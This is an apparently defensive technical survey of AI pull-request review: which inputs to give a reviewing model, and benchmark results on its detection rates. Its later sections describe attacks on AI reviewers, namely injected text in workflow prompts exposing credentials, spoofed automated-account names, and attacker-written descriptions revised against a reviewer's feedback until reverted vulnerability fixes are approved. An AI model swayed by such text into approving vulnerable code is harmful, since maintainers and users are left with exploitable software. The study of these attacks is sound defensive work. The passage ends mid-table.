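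### What an attacker can still do

The filter stops a contributor from writing to the model, but the contributor still decides what code the tools examine. An attacker could hide a serious finding among many trivial ones. Grouping findings by rule handles the simplest version of this attack, because a thousand unused imports become one line with a count. It works less well if the attacker adds a lot of harmless code that triggers the same rule as the real vulnerability.

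Suppose a script shows the model at most 20 findings per rule, and an attacker hides one dangerous case among 500 harmless ones that trigger the same rule. A random sample of 20 would include the dangerous case about 4% of the time. If the script always takes the first 20 by position, the attacker can keep the dangerous case out by placing harmless ones before it. Evron found a related weakness in OpenAnt, one of the harnesses in the study. When its optional scan limit was used, OpenAnt analysed the highest-priority items and dropped the rest without notice.

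Such a limit should therefore not apply to serious security rules, and the report should always include the number of findings the script left out. A sudden flood of findings is also easy to detect, because an ordinary pull request seldom adds 500 new ones. When a pull request adds that many, the workflow can skip the model and ask a person to look. An attacker could use this to waste the maintainers' time, but a project can refuse to review a change until its author has dealt with the findings.

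An attacker can also write a vulnerability that no rule detects, like the one in the file server. A model that receives only the finding about the unused import may accurately tell the maintainers that the tools found one minor problem, and a busy reader could take that as approval.

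## What does metadata add, and what does it let in?

The metadata tier gives the model information that linters don't report, such as how large a change is, which files it touches and whether its author has worked on them before. Its risk depends mostly on whether it also includes the author's free text, because otherwise the author's words can reach the model only through names. Free text gives the author about as much room to write as a diff does, and the model has no code to check it against. Clouatre's "low" risk rating for the whole tier seems fair for file statistics but not for free text.

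### Facts and words compared

The author's text may also be the less useful half. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which fifth of 33,707 pull requests written by AI coding agents would attract the most reviews and comments. They measured the results with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high-effort pull request above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results below are for repositories not used in training.

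| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Main model: size, file types and other facts available at submission | 0.83 |
| Words in the file paths | 0.75 |
| Size of the change alone | 0.65 |
| The description, read by CodeBERT, a small language model | 0.52 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that maintainers can ignore descriptions when sorting pull requests, but their main model still used the description's length, which was one of its three most influential inputs. CodeBERT is also far weaker than current models, which might extract more information from the same text. A pull request that takes a lot of reviewing isn't necessarily defective.

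*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani et al., 2026) found the author's text more useful for predicting whether maintainers would merge a pull request. The best models had F1 scores above 0.95, and text features were among the most influential. However, a model that always predicts a merge also gets a high F1 where maintainers merge most pull requests. An attacker can also easily imitate the text features, which were things like title length and whether the description contained links.

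### Predicting defects without reading the code

Researchers have predicted the risk of individual changes since at least 2000, according to *KG-Commit* (2026). Kamei, Shihab and colleagues' *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013) set the standard measures. "Just-in-time" means predicting the risk when a developer submits the change. The study covered more than 250,000 changes in 11 projects and used 14 measures in five groups.

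| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Spread | The number of subsystems, directories and files changed, and how evenly the changed lines are distributed among the files |
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the files before the change |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a defect |
| History | How many developers have changed the files, how long ago the last changes were, and how many separate changes those were |
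| Experience | The author's earlier changes: all of them, with more weight on recent ones, and in the same subsystems |

The reasoning behind most of these is simple. A change that is spread over many files is harder to understand, and a developer who is new to a file is more likely to break it. Kamei and colleagues measured how evenly a change is spread with entropy. If a change modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files, its entropy is

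H = −(30/60 × log₂ 30/60 + 20/60 × log₂ 20/60 + 10/60 × log₂ 10/60) ≈ 1.46.

The maximum for three files is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, so the normalised value is 0.92. A change almost entirely in one file would score close to 0.

Of the 14 values, only the measure of purpose comes from the author's text. Software searched the commit message for defect numbers and words such as "bug" and "fix". So even this list mixes the two kinds of metadata, and a contributor can alter that value by rewording the message.

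Kamei and colleagues fed the measures into logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each change a probability of introducing a defect. On average, the model caught 64% of the changes that introduced a defect, and 34% of its warnings were correct. The open-source projects had about 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model would flag 3.4 of the 9.4 changes, 1.3 of them correctly. These figures are approximate, because for most projects the researchers identified faulty changes by tracing each later fix back to the change that had last edited the same lines.

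The study also measured how many faulty changes a team would find if it had time to check only 20% of all changed lines. Starting with the changes most likely to be faulty found only 5% of the faulty changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, whereas a random order would find about 20%. This is probably because the riskiest changes are often large and use up the time. A second model, which estimated risk per changed line, found 35%. A team that sorts its queue by risk should therefore also consider how long each change takes to read.

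The 2013 measures are still in use. *KG-Commit* describes them as standard, and *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses such measures to decide which changes need extra fuzzing (testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs). *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) lists six recent prediction models, three of which use only measures of this kind. One of them, LApredict, uses only the number of lines added.

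### Metadata against code at Meta and Amazon

Meta has compared the two kinds of input on a large scale. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict which changes would cause a serious incident for users, so that Meta could hold those back during busy periods and let the rest through. The model then in use was a logistic regression on about a dozen facts, including the share of each file that changed, the number of files, how many changes the author had made before, and whether the same file or folder had caused an earlier incident.

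Abreu and colleagues tested this model against language models that read the title, the author's test plan and the changed code. The test set had about 181,000 changes from the second half of 2023 and 305 incidents. The table shows the share of incidents each model would have caught if Meta had held back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes.

| Model | 5% held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
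|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, reads the code, no training on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, reads the code, trained on past incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Metadata did better than code until Meta trained the language model on past incidents. After that, reading the code caught about 50% more incidents at the 10% level. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding code, because the language models didn't receive the author's history or the file's incident record. Abreu and colleagues still found those facts valuable and added the language model's score to the regression as an input. Meta's current risk score uses both code and metadata, according to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025).

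When incidents are this rare, most warnings are wrong even if the model scores well. At the 10% level, the metadata model would have held back about 18,000 changes to stop 85 incidents, or roughly one incident for every 210 changes held back. Abreu and colleagues point out that the model could flag a change that only adds comments if the file had caused an incident before.

Metadata helped less at Amazon's Prime Video, although the study there used fewer kinds of it. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) left out the history of the files and, for privacy reasons, the author's history. They trained a classifier on 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. Its F1 was 0.565 with only size measures, such as lines added and files changed, and 0.809 with only measures of the code itself, such as its length and how deeply its conditions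 were nested. Removing the size measures from the full set made almost no difference.

A script could calculate numerical measures of complexity from the code and give them to a reviewing model without including anything the contributor wrote. This would give the metadata tier some of the benefit of the code at little risk. Kurup and colleagues had a language model calculate the measures because their scripts for individual languages kept breaking, but that exposes a model to the code. A project with only one or two languages could probably maintain the scripts.

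They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly whether each change was risky. It received the diff, the description and the calculated measures, but its best F1 was only 0.261. The published rates imply that it flagged about a quarter of all changes and that about one flag in six was correct. Current models may do better, but for a risk score, a small classifier trained on the team's own history looks like a better choice than a prompt.

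### What a language model can do with metadata

None of these studies gave a language model metadata alone, so its usefulness in this tier is mostly a matter of judgment. It could plausibly help find the right reviewer. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. For a random selection of these, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to proceed without that person's approval. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. However, a lower risk score doesn't prove that there were fewer incidents.

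In a second trial, Paraspatki and colleagues chose reviewers with a new model that gave more weight to recent work on the same files and with the same author. These reviewers wrote 9.94% more comments and approved 7.77% more changes than those the old model picked. Both models were ranking models trained on past reviews, so a team with enough data doesn't need a language model to choose reviewers. A language model might help a smaller project that has a written list of each person's expertise but too little history to train on.

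A language model is better suited to comparing a pull request's stated purpose with the files it changes. If a pull request is described as a spelling fix in the documentation but edits a workflow file, the model can flag the mismatch without seeing any code. This should catch careless attackers and honest mistakes. But the check requires the author's text, and an attacker who expects it can write a title vague enough to fit any file.

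*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. It first checks metadata such as the author's role and time at the company, the state of the change and the area of the code. The system doesn't approve a change written by an employee on those grounds alone. A language model has to read the code first, because checks on metadata and file paths "cannot determine what a code change actually does", as Adams and colleagues write. The model can also decide that the change needs a closer look. The system excludes open-source code, where the author may be a stranger.

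In the file-server example, the structural metadata shows that the change affects only two lines in one file, which suggests low risk, but also that the contributor is new to the project. The most useful fact is that `server.py` controls which files visitors receive, so a project that lists its sensitive files can send every change to it for a full review. The title, "Simplify path check", also helps, but an attacker could have chosen one that didn't mention the check.

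Structural metadata is accurate, but an attacker can manipulate it by dividing a change into several small ones, or by first submitting harmless changes to build up experience. A score that the contributor can see is easier to manipulate. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the screen that Meta shows its developers, which in one case flags a test plan for being only two characters long. An employee will probably respond by testing the change properly, but an attacker might just write a longer plan.

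### File names and branch names

When a prompt contains only structural metadata, a contributor's words get in mainly through file names. Git alters some of these names before printing them, and *Add core.quotepath configuration variable*, an early change to git, explains that this makes them safer for scripts that parse the output. Git puts an unusual path in double quotes and writes its special characters as backslash codes, according to *Documentation* (2017), a patch to its manual. It always encodes tabs, line breaks, other control characters, double quotes and backslashes. By default, it also encodes every non-ASCII byte.

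The quoting prevents a contributor from using a line break in a file name to make one file look like two entries in a list. This protects Clouatre's example workflow for this tier. But git doesn't escape spaces or ordinary words, so a sentence in a file name reaches the model unchanged.

Two common settings weaken the protection further. With `core.quotePath` set to false, git prints non-ASCII characters unchanged. Projects with file names in Japanese or Russian need this, but it also allows invisible characters and letters that look like English ones. With the option `-z`, git prints every name unchanged and separates the names with null characters, as *Documentation* notes. This format is good for scripts to read, but a script shouldn't then copy the names into a prompt.

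Branch names follow stricter rules. Git forbids spaces, control characters, tildes, carets, colons and two dots in a row. A script can test a name with `git check-ref-format`, which signals an error if it breaks the rules. But words joined by hyphens or slashes are valid, so a name that passes the check isn't necessarily safe.

Length limits don't help much either. Linux limits each file or folder name to 255 bytes, but a path can contain many folders and can normally be up to 4,096 bytes long. A pull request can also add many files. Branch names can be long too, because git stores them as paths by default.

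Most recorded problems with AI reviewers involve fields other than file and branch names. The security company Wiz examined popular AI actions for GitHub workflows in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*. All the actions it reviewed include text in their prompts that an attacker can write, such as titles and comments. Some clean the text first. The Claude Code action, for example, removes hidden comments and invisible characters, but such cleaning leaves plain sentences intact. Wiz shows how injected text can expose credentials through the model's tools, but describes no attack through a file or branch name. Such an attack is plausible because these names end up in the same prompt, but it may be less attractive while longer fields are available.

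Wiz found attacks that rely on account names. The Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action normally run only for people who can write to the repository, but maintainers can make exceptions for automated accounts. Both actions recognised such an account by the ending of its name, without checking whether the project had installed it. If maintainers had allowed all automated accounts, anyone could create one and start the model. If they had allowed one by name and the name was still free, an attacker could register it. OpenAI has since changed its action, and Anthropic has clarified its documentation. A reviewer that uses contributor history has the same weakness if it looks people up by name. It should use the platform's permanent account number and recorded permissions. It shouldn't rely on the name and email address in a commit, because the contributor types them in.

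### Labels in place of names

As with tool findings, a script can remove most of these routes by giving the model only categories and numbers that the maintainers defined. The table shows this for the file-server example.

| Field | What the model receives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| File path | The file type, and the maintainers' label for the file or directory | Python; "serves files to visitors, sensitive" |
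| Line counts | The same numbers | 1 added, 1 removed |
| Account name | The number of merged pull requests and the access level, from the platform | 0; outside contributor |
| Title and commit messages | One category from a fixed list | Refactoring |
| Description, branch name, email address | Nothing | |

The category in the fourth row still lets the reviewer partly compare a change's purpose with its files. Pansuriya and colleagues sorted pull requests into fixes, features, refactoring, documentation and unknown by searching the title and description for keywords. If a script does this for the title, an attacker can choose the wrong one of the five categories but can't add text to it.

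Like the linter's settings, the labels need to come from the base branch. Files in unfamiliar places need their own label, such as "new directory", and the workflow should send them to a person. A default of "ordinary" would let an attacker avoid a sensitive label by creating a new folder.

Labels that reduce scrutiny need the most care. To highlight risky code, Liu and colleagues set the score to zero for any file whose path matches one of 16 patterns for tests, reasoning that tests rarely cause incidents. That is reasonable inside a company. In a public project, a contributor could name a harmful file to match one of these patterns, so a label such as "test" or "documentation" should never exempt a file from review.

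Once every name is replaced, a few fixed rules could do much of the routing, leaving a language model little to do except explain why a pull request needs attention. The model can't judge the change itself, because another newcomer's correct repair of the same line in `server.py` could produce exactly the same record as the faulty repair.

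## How much more does a model find with the diff and the code around it?

A correct fix to `server.py` and a faulty one can have identical metadata but different diffs. In the file-server example, the diff includes both checks and the surrounding lines, so a model that knows Python can work out that the new check is too loose and that the contributor's description is false.

The diff leaves open how much harm the mistake can do. The model can answer the following questions only from other code.

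| Question | Where the answer is | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file name come from a visitor? | The code that calls `open_file` | If the program only passes names from its own fixed list, visitors can't exploit the mistake |
| Does the caller already reject names that lead out of the folder? | The same code | An earlier check might stop the request |
| Does a folder such as `/srv/files-private` exist? | The deployment script | Without such a neighbour, the new check gives nothing away |
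| Does anything else in the file use `Path`? | The rest of `server.py` | If not, the import can go |

A reviewer can recommend keeping the old check without answering any of these, but the answers decide how urgent the problem is.

In other cases, the changed lines look correct and are wrong only because of the unchanged code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Wasmtime, a program that runs untrusted code in a sandbox. The change made one function expect a different kind of index number, but an unchanged caller still passed the old kind, so the program could access the wrong table. A model that reads only the diff might suspect this, but it would have to open the caller to confirm it.

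### How often the diff is enough

About half of the problems in open-source pull requests seem to be visible in the diff. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had engineers label review comments by how much code a reviewer needs to write them. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) sorted pull requests by where the evidence for the human reviewers' comments was. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the bugs in CRBugBench, their collection of known bugs from open-source projects and two large private repositories.

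| Study | Items | Visible in the diff | Needs something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,505 comments | 50% | 50% |
| Kumar | 350 pull requests | 66% | 34% |
| Yang and colleagues, CRBugBench, open source | 1,000 bugs | 46% | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, CRBugBench, private | 800 bugs | 23% | 77% |

Kumar's share is probably too high because it is based on whether the reviewer's comment was attached to a changed line, and reviewers often comment there even when they needed other code to spot the problem. The low share in the private repositories matters more for large companies. Those repositories averaged more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects, and confirming a bug in the private ones more often required knowledge of the project.

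### A test in which more context lowered the scores

Kumar, an independent researcher, found that models did worse when given more code, which is surprising if half of the problems need more than the diff. Kumar's benchmark, SWE-PRBench, consists of 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source repositories, about 70% of them in Python. The model should find the issues that human reviewers raised before the merge. Kumar required at least two substantive human comments per pull request and excluded those where AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments.

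Eight models reviewed 100 of these pull requests. The evidence was in the changed lines in 40 of them, elsewhere in the same file in another 40, and in other files in the remaining 20. Each model received three versions of the prompt. The lengths below are in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

| Setting | Contents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | Up to four files of the diff, a summary of the change written by a language model, the title, a shortened description and other metadata | 2,000 |
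| Diff and file content | The same, plus existing code from around the changes and notes on how parts of the program connect | 2,200 |
| Most context | The same, plus outlines of the tests | 2,500 |

Another model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each comment raised the same issue as a human comment, made some other reasonable point, or described something false. The table shows the share of human-flagged issues each model found with the diff, and its composite score in all three settings.

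| Model | Issues found, diff | Score, diff | Score, file content | Score, most context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
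| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

No model found more than about 31% of the issues. Kumar's abstract gives the range as 15–31%, but the lowest figure in the results table is 21%. All eight models scored lower with the most context than with the diff. Kumar calls the decline monotonic, meaning that scores fell at every step, but the two Mistral models' scores rose slightly at the last one.

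The composite score measures more than the number of issues found. Kumar calculates it as

score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × similarity + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × false claims − 0.15 × repetition − 0.10 × surplus comments.

Recall is the share of human-flagged issues that the model found, and precision is the share of its comments that were correct matches. Sonnet's score fell by 0.068 between the first setting and the last. A drop of 17 percentage points in recall alone would cause that, but so would a smaller drop combined with more false claims. The results table gives recall only for the diff setting, so it isn't clear how much the models' recall fell.

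The scores fell most where the added code should have helped. When the evidence was elsewhere in the same file, adding file content cut Sonnet's score from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek's from 0.20 to 0.10. Their scores for issues in the changed lines barely changed. Kumar thinks the models lose track of the changed lines when unchanged code appears next to them as plain text. This is plausible, but Kumar didn't test it, for example by marking the changed lines more clearly. The file content may instead have displaced something useful, since the prompt grew by only 200 tokens even though 400 to 800 were allowed for file content.

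Several features of the test limit what it says about the diff tier:

- The prompts were tiny. The diff got at most 1,200 tokens and four files, while the median pull request changed six files and added 158 lines. The models had little chance of finding issues in code they never received, so a model with the whole diff would probably find more than 31%.
- The "diff only" setting wasn't only a diff. According to Kumar, adding the generated summary improved the prompts more than any other revision. The metadata even included the category of difficulty, which hinted at where the evidence was.
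- Kumar is the only author and checked the judge's decisions on just 30 comments. A second judge model produced the same order of settings, but on only ten pull requests.
- Newer models have replaced all eight, and GPT-4o was already old at the time of the test.

Kumar found that small pieces of surrounding code chosen by a fixed script didn't help these models. That finding is too narrow to justify Kumar's advice that teams give reviewers only the diff.

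### Context from a search and context from an agent

Zhang and colleagues tested more ways of supplying context. Five models reviewed 200 pull requests from 50 projects in ten programming languages, always with the title and description. One setting added only the diff. In two others, a search also added three pieces of code from the repository, chosen either by shared words or by an embedding model, which compares the meaning of texts. In the last setting, the models ran inside Claude Code and opened files themselves. The table gives F1 scores.

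| Model | Diff alone | With code of similar meaning | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.161 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.067 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.140 | 0.144 | 0.068 |

Adding similar code made almost no difference, and four of the five models did slightly worse with it. Zhang and colleagues report that searching by shared words helped some models a lot and hurt others a lot, but this seems to be a mistake in their main table. The table's recall figures match the more detailed ones elsewhere in the paper only if its rows belong to different models. With the rows rearranged to match, no model's F1 changes by more than 0.007.

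Every model tested with the agent wrote far fewer comments and was more precise, though for some the gain in precision was small. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.35 comments for each piece of a diff without the agent and 0.11 with it. Sonnet's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. The other models found just 3–5% of the issues with the agent. A team that mainly wants to avoid noise might prefer the agent with Sonnet, the only model whose F1 improved.

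Agents seemed to gain the most on issues that depended on other files. Without an agent, the models found a smaller share of the issues that needed the whole repository than of those visible in the diff. Most agents found a larger share of the repository-level issues. DeepSeek, for example, found 8.0% of them and 4.3% of the diff-level ones. These breakdowns don't fully agree with the agents' overall recall, so they are only a rough guide.

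Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 found 43% of the repository-level issues with only the diff, the title and the description. It may have guessed correctly about code it couldn't read, since names and common conventions reveal a lot. The reference comments may also have made the test easier. Language models, including all five that were tested, wrote 1,114 of the 1,505 comments, which engineers then checked. The models were therefore partly graded on finding issues they had already raised.

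These agents all ran in Claude Code, so the low recall may not apply to agents in other programs. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which uses the same pull requests to compare review systems, notes that Claude Code's built-in review command runs in a general-purpose loop and has no tools made for reviewing.

### The record of how a change was written

When an AI agent writes the code, a reviewer can also receive the agent's trajectory, a record of the original request, the agent's notes, the commands it ran and their results. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this record helps. Three coding agents each completed 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the resulting 339 changes through two review tools. The reviewer could always open the repository, so this report places the study's "diff-only" condition in the repository tier.

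| What the reviewer received | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Diff and repository | 23.0% |
| The same, plus the full record | 25.9% |
| The same, plus only the messages from the record | 29.0% |
| The same, plus the record organised into questions to check | 30.4% |

The full record helped in four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool, and made the results slightly worse in the other two, where GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own code. The reviewers opened only about 10% of the record, which may explain why shorter or better organised versions worked better. The version with questions cost the most, at $1.13–2.06 for a typical review, compared with $0.36–0.56 without the record and $0.45–0.60 with the messages alone.

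One task shows how the record can help. An agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts data into typed objects, and wrote that its new code would still call the conversion functions that developers had registered. The reviewer tested this claim by registering such a function and running the new code, and found that the code ignored the function. The final diff doesn't show that the agent made this assumption.

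Part of the gain may simply come from the original request, which is included in the record and which the reviewer without the record didn't receive. Knowing what a change is supposed to do makes it easier to notice what is missing. Luo and colleagues didn't test the request on its own.

The 882 reference comments are also artificial, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them by comparing each change with the task's official solution. The method seems reasonable, because a similar procedure recovered 81% of the human comments on 100 real pull requests. But the study doesn't report precision, so the longer reviews may also contain more false alarms. In a public project, the record would be another long text that an outside contributor could write or edit.

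### Why more context helps in some tests and not in others

How the context is chosen probably explains much of the disagreement. Kumar's script added the same kinds of material to every prompt, and Zhang and colleagues' search added code that resembled the change. Neither chose context to answer a specific question about the change. The data-flow traces that helped models sort scanner warnings were chosen to answer a question, because they followed the path that determined whether each warning was true. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a study of deliberately harmful pull requests, also found that more repository context didn't consistently help, and concluded that selecting the right evidence matters more than the amount.

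In the file server example, a search for similar code would probably return other functions that handle paths. They look relevant but don't show what calls `open_file` or whether a neighbouring folder exists. Exact searches for `open_file` and `/srv/files` would answer both questions. An agent can run these searches, read the results and decide what to look up next. It can also run the program. In the CRBugBench tests, Claude Opus 5 installed the development tools for one project and built part of it to prove that a required file was missing from the finished product.

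The benefit of context also depends on how many issues the model may report. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding neighbouring code and similar past changes improved the results by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue, but by 1.16 points when it had to name only the main one. Context that reveals a second problem is of little use when the model may report only one. The same could apply to agents told to report only important findings.

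Finally, an agent needs enough reasoning effort to use its access. Yang and colleagues ran the small model GPT-5.6 Luna on CRBugBench at different effort levels, with the same repository available each time. It found about 36% of the bugs at the lowest level and 57% at the highest, which cost 23 times as much. A cheaper method was to ask for comprehensive findings ranked by severity. This raised recall by about five points for three of the four large models tested, at a similar cost to reviews without the request. It made no clear difference for Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

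### What newer models find

The models that Kumar and Zhang and colleagues tested are out of date. Three tests from autumn 2026 give a better idea of current performance, although one used older models.

| Test | Known problems | What the model receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2 | 174 bugs | The diff | 34%, GPT-5-mini |
| CRBugBench, open source | 1,000 bugs | The diff, title, description and repository | 72%, Claude Opus 5 |
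| SecPRBench | 265 vulnerabilities | The diff, commit message and repository | 78%, Grok 4.6 |

The repository may not explain the difference between 34% and 72%, because the models differ too. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nothing newer than GPT-5.2 and a few smaller models. GPT-5-mini was tested on both general bug tests, which allows a rough comparison. With only the diff and a chance to criticise and revise its own review, it found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, all of which people had discovered after the merge. With the whole repository, it found 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people had discovered after the merge.

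The comparison suggests that newer models account for more of the difference than the repository does, but it doesn't prove that the repository was useless to GPT-5-mini. Pereira and colleagues used a language model to remove bugs that didn't seem detectable from the code change, which made their test easier. They also traced each fix back to the last change to the same lines. This can identify the wrong pull request, so some pull requests in the test may not contain the bug the reviewer was supposed to find.

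Results also differ widely between models within each test. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs in its first five comments and Opus 5 found 71.9%, although only five months separated the two models and both had the same access. In the SecPRBench results by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-6 Sol found 76.2%, using the same software and level of effort. GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 found about as many as GPT-6 Sol.

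Even better models still have more trouble with problems that lie outside the diff. On CRBugBench, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff, after allowing for factors such as the size of the change and the severity of the bug. If a model had an even chance of finding a bug that depends on other code, it would have about a 72% chance of finding a similar bug visible in the diff. Agents also did much worse in the private repositories, where a smaller share of bugs were visible in the diff. That difference explained about a fifth of the gap.

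Agents usually open the right file but often fail to identify the bug. Across the CRBugBench runs, they opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time and commented on it 80.2% of the time, but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. In 68% of the misses in SecPRBench, the agent reported a finding about the right file but gave the wrong explanation. Agents reach the right file partly because the diff almost always includes it. They still have to connect it with code elsewhere, which gets harder as the cause involves more files. The agents found about 70% of the target vulnerabilities when the cause lay in one file, but less than 40% when it involved five or more.

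Specialised security software had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's recall in SecPRBench by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported no findings at all. Anthropic's Defending Code software raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, but it cost about ten times the typical amount and produced many more findings for someone to read.

None of these studies tested a late-2026 model on the same changes with the diff alone and then with the repository, so we don't know how much the repository helps current models. CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) reports the company's own test, in which GPT-6 Astra found, in relative terms, about 4% more labelled bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and 20% more in difficult reviews that involved several files. CodeRabbit notes that these gains don't show that more context alone improves a model's performance. They do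 indirectly suggest that stronger models make better use of the repository, which would make Kumar's advice to leave it out less relevant over time.

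## How easily can the author of a change mislead a model that reads it?

Most of the detection rates above come from changes whose authors weren't trying to hide anything. Several research groups have measured how often an attacker can use the text around a change, or the code itself, to get a vulnerability approved. The attacks' success rates range from about 1% to 100%, and seem to depend mainly on whether the attacker could learn from each rejection and on how capable the reviewer was.

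### Descriptions tailored to the reviewer

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested two products that open-source projects use. They chose 33 vulnerabilities that 20 projects had already fixed, and prepared pull requests that undid the fixes. Claude Code reviewed 17 of these with the projects' own review prompts, and CodeRabbit reviewed the other 16. The test should favour the reviewer, because the project's history contains the fix.

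When the text only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit's three approvals came from a bug in its software, and it rejected those pull requests too when the bug's repair was simulated. Both reviewers could therefore recognise nearly all the vulnerabilities from the code.

The first attack added stock claims to the text, such as that an expert had written the code or that it was correct. In 264 attempts, these claims turned only one rejection into an approval, and that pull request failed all five repeat reviews. Some claims had the opposite effect. For example, Claude Code approved one pull request with neutral text but rejected it when the description claimed a protection that the code removed.

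In the second attack, a language model wrote a description with arguments about the specific code. If the reviewer rejected the pull request, the model rewrote the description to answer the objections, up to ten times. The first description succeeded in 15 of the 33 cases, and revision raised the total to 32. Four of those 32 had already passed with neutral text, so the tailored text changed the verdict in 28 of the remaining 29 cases. All the attacks on Claude Code succeeded within four revisions, and each round cost less than $2.

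Much of the attack's success came from using the reviewer's feedback. For each of the 17 cases that needed revision, Alexopoulos and colleagues generated ten new descriptions without showing the model any reviews. At least one passed review in seven cases, but none of those passed all five repeat reviews. The pull requests from the main attack passed 76% of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66% by CodeRabbit.

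An attacker can do all of this in private. Anyone can copy a public project along with its review prompt, or connect a private copy to CodeRabbit, and then submit only the version that passed. The maintainers see only the final pull request, not the earlier rejections.

The one attack that failed would have restored a call to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged the call every time, whatever the description said. Linters also have rules for such functions, and a misleading description can't change what they flag.

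### Hiding the author's text from the reviewer

Alexopoulos and colleagues then removed parts of the text from the successful pull requests and repeated the reviews. Unclear verdicts count as approvals in the table.

| Text in the pull request | Approved by Claude Code, of 17 | Approved by CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 3 |
| Tailored, nothing hidden | 17 | 15 |
| Tailored, description hidden | 5 | 11 |
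| Tailored, description and commit messages hidden | 1 | 4 |
| Tailored, description and code comments hidden | 1 | 4 |
| Tailored, all three hidden | 1 | 3 |

Hiding the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases, and also hiding the commit messages and comments restored it in 12 of the other 16. The remaining four were the ones that also passed with neutral text, so hiding all three removed the whole effect of the attack.

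The description swayed Claude Code more than it swayed CodeRabbit. With the description hidden, most of the attacks that still worked on CodeRabbit needed both the commit messages and the comments. Hiding only the description therefore may not solve the problem.

The attacker in this test wrote the text for a reviewer that would read all of it. An attacker who knew that the reviewer never sees the description would put more effort into the comments. The test also covered only attacks, so it doesn't show what an honest contributor loses when the reviewer can't read their explanation.

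### Which false claims work

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) compared 15 kinds of misleading description. They also reversed real security fixes and had eight models review the resulting changes as agents that could read the diff and search the repository. They prompted the models for an ordinary review without mentioning security. The attacker had only one attempt at each pull request.

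The benchmark contains 1,062 pull requests, selected from 2,250 because at least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had approved them. Both models rejected the other 1,188, so rejection rates on the full set would be higher. The selection also puts those two models at a disadvantage, since each pull request had misled at least one of them.

| Claim in the description | Share of pull requests rejected |
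|---|---|
| Someone already approved this change | Below 35% for the weaker models |
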